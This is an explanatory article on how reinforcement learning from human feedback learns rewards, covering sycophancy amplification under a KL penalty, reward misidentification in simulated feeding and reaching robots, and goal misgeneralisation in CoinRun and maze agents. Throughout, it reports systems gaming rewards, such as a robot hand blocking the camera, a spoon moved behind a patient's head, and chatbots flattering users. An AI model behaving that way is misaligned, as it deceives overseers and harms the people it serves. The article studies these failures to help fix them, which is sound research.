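# How biased data and poor generalisation keep reinforcement learning systems from learning human values

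## How a machine is taught what people want, and where the lesson can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For example, a chess program's policy turns a board position into a move, and a chatbot's policy turns a user's message into a probability for every possible reply. Training changes the policy but not how the reward is calculated, so the designers have to build whatever they want into the reward.

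A reward is easy to define for chess, because the rules say what counts as a win, but nobody knows how to define one for most of what people care about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often favour behaviour that satisfies nobody. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

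The usual solution is to learn the reward from people, who may demonstrate a task, rate attempts at it, correct them, or pick the better of two. The resulting data is limited because it records only how particular people judged particular behaviours, with the attention and information they had at the time. The finished system is then used in situations that the data doesn't cover. Much of what goes wrong when machines learn human values comes from biased data and from poor generalisation to these new situations.

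### From comparisons to a trained policy

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano and colleagues popularised its modern form on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, then applied it to language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the same sequence of steps as standard.

The teaching starts with people comparing examples of the system's behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, they watched two clips, each a second or two long, and marked the one they preferred or called a tie. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. After only 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips, even though nobody had written a reward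 for doing them.

For language models, people judge texts instead of clips. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labellers wrote good answers to customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked several machine-written answers to the same prompt. Records of which answer or behaviour people preferred are called preference data.

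People cannot judge every attempt a system makes in training, so the next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score and stands in for the people from then on. The fitting needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

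If A and B have equal scores, people should choose A 50% of the time. If A scores 1 point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference in points predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

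The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a score has no natural zero. The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one thing over another, not how much they care. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. An evaluator always sees that actions of type A are worth 1. The value of type B actions is easy to overlook, so they look worth 10 to the same evaluator in 40% of cases and worthless in the rest. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, which under Bradley-Terry puts it about 0.4 ahead, although B is worth at least four times as much on average. Raters also make some mistakes however obvious the choice, so Christiano and colleagues had to assume a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

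Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The policy starts as a copy of the base model, meaning the pretrained or instruction-tuned language model on which the developers build. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. Developers add a charge for moving away from the base model, the KL penalty, so that training maximises

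average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model)

The KL divergence here is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often produce nonsense that scores well.

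This objective has an exact solution, which does most of the explanatory work in what follows:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(new/old) − reward/β. Up to a constant, this average is the KL divergence between the new policy and the right-hand side of the formula, rescaled to sum to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on this formula. DPO rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so that preference data can train the policy without a separate reward model.

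### How a small error becomes a common habit

Suppose that flattering answers are no better than plain ones, but raters slightly prefer them, and the reward model ends up scoring them 0.5 too high. In a single comparison, the Bradley-Terry model converts that gap into a 62% preference for the flattering answer, when the correct figure is 50%. Someone checking the reward model against new human choices could easily overlook such a small error.

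If we train a policy with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 on a reward model that scores flattering answers 0.5 higher than other answers, the optimal policy multiplies the base model's odds of flattering by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If the base model flattered 1% of the time, the odds rise from 1:99 to 148:99, and the policy flatters about 60% of the time.

The result depends heavily on β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising. At 0.5, the same error would raise flattery only from 1% to 2.7%, while at 0.05, a value other researchers use, flattery would reach 99.6%. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, and real runs may stop well short of it. It also applies to DPO, which keeps the KL constraint implicitly, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out.

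Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived a general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the base model's own answers, the behaviour correlates with higher values of exp(reward/β). The starting frequency also matters. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 answers stays rare even after its frequency is multiplied by 148, so a base model that hardly ever endorses a user's false belief is fairly safe from this mechanism, even with a biased reward.

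To test how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake, researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Because the researchers deliberately produced both kinds of answer, this figure describes the reward models and doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would flatter users. They also sampled answers freely from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more samples, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. So optimisation amplifies whatever the reward favours, and it reduces flattery where the reward model ranks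 the answers correctly.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop the increase, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. In the example above, a penalty of exactly 0.5 returns flattery to 1%. This correction requires detecting agreement reliably, including agreement conveyed through framing or selective emphasis, and training may push the policy towards forms of agreement that the detector misses. The researchers leave testing the correction to future work.

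### Three faults with the same symptom

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It can be hard to tell these apart from outside, for example if a health chatbot, once in use, reassures people who ought to see a doctor.

The raters may have marked soothing answers above accurate ones because they liked being reassured. The data are then an inaccurate record of what people want, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

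Or the raters may have picked the accurate answer every time, but nearly all the questions came from people with nothing much wrong, so the accurate answer was also the reassuring one. A reward model that scores accuracy and one that scores reassurance predict those choices equally well. Reassurance is here a spurious feature, meaning one that goes along with what people want in the training data but is not what they want. The two models differ only on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as a question from someone with chest pain.

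Even if the reward model is right about everything, including chest pain, the policy may have been trained only on questions from healthy people. Reassuring everyone would then earn full reward throughout training, so nothing would push the policy towards a different rule. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

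These failures need different repairs. More careful raters would help only if the original raters had chosen badly. A reward model that has learned to favour reassurance needs comparisons about sick people, and more comparisons about healthy people will not correct it. If the reward was right, better feedback will not help, and the policy needs training on the cases it has not seen.

There is good evidence that people give mistaken feedback. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because to them this looked the same as reaching for it. In another study they cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

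Such cases reflect a more basic gap between what people choose or approve of and what they value. RLHF has its roots in revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. A choice is evidence about someone's values, but it also depends on what they could see, what they knew and which options they had. Approval has the same weakness, so a patient can approve of an answer that harms them. Researchers usually check a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results. This test relies on the same approval as the training, so it tends to miss the same errors.

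OpenAI said that its procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, with no guarantee that it matched those of any broader group. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as those who had. This is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves open how a single reward should represent people who disagree, when the fitting averages over their preferences.

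A reward model can fit its data and still fail elsewhere because many different scoring rules can agree on the same comparisons. Casper and colleagues note that this can remain so even with unlimited data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a limitation of current methods that they often pick up correlations instead of the actual causes of people's judgements. For example, if the base model tends to sound confident when it is right, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

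### Why training leads away from the data

RLHF produces out-of-distribution inputs even when the world does not change. The preference data consist of answers from the base model, but the policy differs slightly from that model after the first update. Further training keeps moving the policy towards high-scoring answers, whether their scores are deserved or result from an error.

The reward model's errors are likely to be worst where it has the least data. Suppose the base model gives a certain type of answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 1.5. A thousand comparisons contain only 2,000 answers, so the raters most likely never saw one of this type and could not mark it down. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of this type of answer by e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, so that it makes up 99.7% of what the policy writes. Casper and colleagues note that reward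 models are typically inaccurate away from their data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this in a toy task with two-dimensional actions and a known true reward. Their reward model ranked the starting policy's actions well, but it became less accurate as training changed the policy, and the true reward rose for a while and then declined. They also show why more data on the base model's answers would not fix this. A reward model too simple to match human judgement exactly will make some errors, and the version that best fits the base model's answers is generally not the one that best fits the current policy's answers.

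A language model can be trained so hard against its reward model that its score rises while the real quality of its output falls, which is called overoptimisation. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* includes an example based on a forum post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. An overoptimised model summarised the post as being about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and ended with a string of abuse.

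The KL penalty is the easiest defence to apply, but it is indiscriminate. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 in the flattery example cuts the multiplier from 148 to 2.7, and it makes the same cut for any real improvement that the reward model scores 0.5 higher.

A better defence is to keep asking people as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. They concluded that feedback has to continue throughout training. Because new labels cost money, Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without them by refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current policy would be likely to give. With a one-billion-parameter model that summarised forum posts, three rounds of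 this raised the share of summaries judged better than the reference from 62.9% to 73.6%. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the summaries. In a separate single run, they got about two thirds of the gain by keeping the old reward model and only measuring the KL penalty from a more recent version of the policy, so reweighting may explain only part of the improvement.

Even with new comparisons, people can only choose among outputs the policy still produces. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates gradually fill the new data, while those it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing outputs with the underrated features, raters can no longer show a preference for them.

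## A feeding robot that learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still lead to bad behaviour when used to train a policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) systematically studied this problem, called reward misidentification, with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. One robot had to feed a patient with a spoon, but the reward it was trained on kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head.

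### Three tasks with a known right answer

In the reaching task, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot arm carries food to a patient's mouth, and in the scratching task, it scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator includes a formula for the true reward. For reaching, this is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a penalty for effort.

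Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it acting with different amounts of randomness, from none to completely random, which produced runs of very different quality. They then used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. No people took part, and every label in the main experiment was correct, so biased feedback cannot explain the results.

The largest dataset had 52,326 comparisons, made up of all the possible pairs of just 324 runs. A small neural network learned a reward from them using the Bradley-Terry model. A new policy then trained on this learned reward for a million steps, and another trained on the true reward for just as long. The researchers checked the reward model on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new runs.

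| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

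The last two columns show that the fault lies in the learned reward. In all three tasks it scored the bad policy above the good one, so it would not have led even a better training algorithm to switch to the good policy. If the reward had been sound and reinforcement learning had failed to find the behaviour it favoured, the good policy would have scored higher.

The same test can also show that a reward model is not to blame for a failure. The researchers tried a simulated running robot, and with the largest dataset the learned reward gave 816 points to the good policy and only 191 to the policy trained on that learned reward. They attributed this failure to the reinforcement learning.

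### A sign error that the data could hide

Let d be the spoon's signed distance from the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A sensible reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. A reward model might learn −d instead.

If the spoon approaches from the front in every training run, d is never negative, so −|d| and −d give every run the same score. Neither more comparisons among such runs nor a test on new runs of the same kind could distinguish the two formulas. But 5 cm behind the mouth, −|d| gives −5 and −d gives +5, while both give 0 at the mouth. With −d as the reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose the spoon behind the head over the spoon at the mouth 99.3% of the time. This reward also adds up over time, so a policy gains more by keeping the spoon there.

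In the real data, most but not all runs approached from the front, so some comparisons could have contradicted the signed formula, though probably too few to matter. If 2% of comparisons depended on what happened behind the head, a reward model could get all of them wrong and still be 98% accurate. Tien and colleagues confirmed the error by calculating how the learned reward changed with each input. The slope for the spoon's position should have reversed once the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed nearly constant.

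The feeding policy still succeeded in 60% of runs, but its average true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, joint speed correlated very slightly with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. A small weight does little harm at the usual speeds. If each unit of speed earns 0.1 points, a difference of 2 units is worth only 0.2, but a policy that reaches a speed of 50 collects 5 points at every step. The reward model had correctly ranked ordinary runs with a folded arm below successful reaching, but its training data included no runs in which the arm folded and then spun very fast.

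Both are cases of causal confusion, in which a model relies on a spurious feature. Unlike in goal misgeneralisation, the fault is in the reward.

### What made the failures worse

One precaution is to remove irrelevant inputs. In the reaching task, the reward model received joint angles and speeds that had no bearing on the true reward, and the policy improved almost steadily as the researchers removed them. This did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which any reward for feeding needs.

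The researchers simulated a rater who usually picked the better of two runs but sometimes chose the wrong one when they were close. About 3% of the labels were wrong, and the resulting policies were much worse than with perfect labels, even though the reward model's test accuracy was as high or higher. One set of reward models reached 99.5% accuracy on validation data but led to worse behaviour than models that had learned from less data and reached 98.5%.

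Missing information did even more harm. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. Success fell to 4%, compared with 97% in the same set of experiments when the reward model had full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the robot could sense enough to do the task, and the reward model needed the missing information more than the policy did.

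Larger reward models did not reliably help. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the training data, but less closely in the situations that the policy reached. None of the changes tried solved the scratching task, including more data, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs. In that task, the robot must touch the right spot, move the contact point and keep the force low, all at once. Performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a ready-made input that indicated a successful scratch. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a run, and so misses a rule whose parts matter only in combination.

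### Which extra data help

More data of the same kind gave mixed results. As the dataset grew from 780 comparisons to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. The success rate never got above 10% for reaching or 1.3% for scratching.

Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data with a KL penalty. They had no base model to compare the policy with, so they estimated the divergence with a classifier trained to distinguish situations in the reward data from situations the policy reached. Performance got worse, and the policy seems to have exploited the classifier as well as the reward.

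Asking for new comparisons during training should work better, because the rater then sees the bad behaviour. Christiano and colleagues had found this necessary for their Pong agent. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old runs, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The policy still performed poorly, even though test error stayed very low. The large number of old runs may have diluted the effect of the new ones, but the result suggests that repeated queries can't be relied on to fix the problem.

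Which runs people compare may matter more. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid puzzles with deliberate false clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. On runs that go straight to the goal and stop, the water is still when the agent succeeds, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere. Their method picks the run whose place in a ranking would reveal most about the reward, then finds that place with a few comparisons, which also establishes how the run compares with every other run in the ranking.

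On a puzzle with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because the system learned the false clue in fewer of the repeated experiments. Two established ways of choosing informative comparisons often did no better than ordinary RLHF. The evidence is modest, with five repetitions per method and p-values of up to 0.1. The method also chooses from a fixed collection of runs, so it could not have found the space behind the patient's head if no run had gone there.

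A more direct approach is to find the reward's faults from the behaviour of a policy trained on it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written reward, train a policy on it, and collect preferences between that policy's runs and those of a safe reference policy. They use these preferences to learn a correction to add to the reward. When the original reward ranks a pair of runs wrongly, their training rule favours lowering the score of the worse run over raising that of the better one.

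This method suits the spoon problem. A person would compare a run that ends behind the head with an ordinary feeding run, and the correction would lower the reward for moving the spoon there. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed far fewer preferences. The preferences were again synthetic, and the method requires someone to supply the reference policy.

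People can also explain their choices. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube is always red during training. An ordinary reward model using camera images ranked 83% of familiar pairs of runs correctly but only 17% after the colours were swapped, so it relied mostly on colour. The researchers attached a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". They trained the model to base the preference on the part of its internal representation that matched the reason, and to treat the two runs as equal in other respects.

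Adding reasons raised accuracy on the swapped colours from 17% to 71% with two tasks, and from 53% to 96% with four. Without reasons, going from two tasks to four raised accuracy from 17% to 53%, so variety helped by itself. A reason has to be specific enough, however. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" would probably not have prevented the sign error, because it is true of the better runs under either formula.

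### Training a second policy as a check

When people keep giving feedback as a policy learns, the reward model and the policy develop together. The policy may end up behaving well even though the reward model is wrong about states the policy no longer visits. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) test for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

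The researchers used the same kind of simulated running robot and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training made the original policy better and the new one worse. They think this is because the better policy supplied mostly good runs for comparison, so the reward model learned little about the poor behaviour that a new policy starts with. This complicates the advice to collect data from the current policy, since the data also have to cover earlier stages of its training.

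The agent was supposed to stay in the inner room of a small two-room world. Some learned rewards wrongly gave high scores to places in the outer room, which the data hardly covered, and new policies went there. Averaging five reward models removed these failures because the models seldom made the same large error in the same place. But if all five had learned from approaches to the front of a mouth, they could easily share the sign error, and averaging would not remove it. McKinney and colleagues caution that what helped in their simple environments may not help in larger ones.

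### Rewards that rise while the robot fails

Robotics researchers now often use a general model that scores a robot's progress from a video and the instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested three such models in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (June 2026), using videos of real robots that people had rated. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs of videos in the same order as people did. For tool use, the figure was 52–62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

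In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave rising rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while two of the models kept raising its score.

The cause is similar to that of the sign error. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, partly because failures are costly to collect and researchers often filter them out. One of the three models learned to score each moment of a demonstration by the fraction of time that had passed. A successful run usually gets closer to completion as time passes, so elapsed time can serve as a measure of progress until something goes wrong.

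Tian and colleagues therefore ask laboratories and companies to keep and share recordings of failures, including those that occur in routine work. To test the idea, they gave one of the models examples of bad behaviour in its prompt. Written descriptions hardly helped, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for the failures improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They measured agreement with human rankings but did not train policies on the improved rewards, so the experiment supports their proposal without showing that it would prevent misidentification.

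Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 scoring systems in November 2026 on 1,117 videos of real robots, and none reliably lowered its score when the robot lost progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best combined result for detecting these losses, but it caught only 24% of them. The strongest systems were much better at using final scores to pick the most complete run. They may therefore be good enough to sort recordings but unsafe to use as a reward at every step.

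Some developers create the missing examples of failure from successful runs. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) pair videos of successes with the wrong instructions, or cut the videos short. They also report that more accurate reward models led to better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This does not necessarily contradict Tien and colleagues, because the two studies compared different things. Lee and colleagues' reward models varied widely in accuracy, since they included an untrained model and several partly trained ones, and their policies started from demonstrations. Accuracy can distinguish a poor reward model from a decent one, but it is little help in predicting which of two models with 98% accuracy will fail when used to train a policy.

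The other option is to train on real failures. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million recordings, many of them failed or clumsy attempts. A failed attempt is hard to score moment by moment, so they trained the model to pick the better of two runs. It was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier models at telling successful runs from flawed ones.

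But the data also have to contain the right failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a physical robot, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8%. Robometer was good at separating successes from failures overall because most failures were attempts that achieved little, but it could barely tell the right drawer from the wrong one.

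The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty explains the result. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Before training, opening the wrong drawer earned 0.61 on average and opening the right one 0.64, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training therefore made both outcomes more common and weak attempts less common.

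This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They record the initial policy's attempts, label what happened in each, and see whether any kind of failure gets more reward than the attempts it competes with. The check was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they had made seven of the predictions in advance. It needed at most 512 recorded attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it can only detect failures that the initial policy already produces, so it would pass a feeding robot that never put the spoon behind the patient's head before training.

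Luo and colleagues also corrected the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earned no extra reward. The rate of opening the wrong drawer rose from 14% to 16% during training, compared with 14% to 25% under the original reward, and success improved at least as much. The correction requires no human labels, but it does require a simulator in which the objects can be moved back.

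## Game and maze agents that pursued the wrong goal under a correct reward

The feeding robot failed because its learned reward was wrong, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that got 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. But in every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to the end wall.

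The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided monsters and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain how AI systems develop goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

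An agent can succeed often without having learned the right goal. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies along that path. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

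The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than just running right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Their training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions peaked just in front of the wall and hardly changed when the coin appeared or disappeared. So the policy had learned to run right, while the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin.

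Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it, and larger shares helped more. But a few exceptions are not always enough. In a maze game, the researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

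Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or gives more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

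### Competence in the wrong direction

An agent that fails in a new situation may be incompetent there, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show the difference in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a single agent in a three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, an expert partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

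When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of competence, and an agent that does nothing usually earns a reward of about 0 or 1. The researchers then restored the view and replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent skilfully followed this partner around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though its inputs included its rewards. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

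Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by two conditions. The policy must earn low reward in the new situation, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of an aimless rule. To test the second condition, they compare two probabilities for a path τ that the agent took:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | goal) × prior(goal)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | rule) × prior(rule)

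The first sum runs over possible goals and the second over possible fixed rules of movement. If the first is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and one that got stuck when its starting point changed had a 7% probability. The calculation becomes infeasible in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also never formally specifies what counts as low reward.

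Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They count it as capable if it would do the task well after a little further training or with a suitable prompt. Their definition also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning and doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

The distinction matters because the usual remedy for incompetence can make goal misgeneralisation worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of reward. With a better world model, the policy would make fewer blunders, but it would also plan more effectively for the wrong goal.

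### Which goal an agent picks up

Moving the coin reveals a wrong goal only after the agent has been trained. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the wrong goal from the agent's training history. Their agents learned to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals.

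The researchers trained one agent on each of 12 goals, then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each of the eight red and black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if any. They added a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent made 100 attempts at each pair.

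Training had only rewarded an agent for reaching one particular object at a time, so its choices between other objects could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the same formula that reward models use for human choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the rest, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Even so, the preferences were consistent enough for 24 scores to summarise them well.

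Shape generally influenced the preferences more than colour did. An agent trained to find a red cross preferred crosses much more strongly than red things. But an agent trained to find a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of all the features, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an earlier maze experiment. They trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The feature an agent learns to pursue therefore seems to depend on the network and images. Brown and Young attribute their own result to the type of image-processing network they used.

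Agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage limited what the agent learned in the second. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, the agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of such a pair could change the final preferences considerably, but order had no strong effect when the goals shared no feature.

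### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, which depend on the hidden numbers. If the object is alone in the maze, the method predicts that the agent will reach it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−v)).

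For each stage of training, the simulation adjusts the hidden numbers in small steps to increase

probability of reaching the goal + τ × uncertainty of the outcome

The uncertainty (entropy) term stops v from growing without limit, which matches real agents, since they don't become perfect. The slope of this expression with respect to v is (1 − τv) × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal. It is zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops there. The fitted τ was about 0.7, so the limit is v = 1.4, where the probability of reaching the goal is about 80%.

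A simplified case shows why order matters. Suppose all features start at zero and are equally easy to learn, so each stage splits the missing value equally between the goal's colour and its shape. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.7 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.7 because it is red, so training on it adds only another 0.7, split equally between red and cross.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
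|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The diamond keeps its value after the goal has changed, red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

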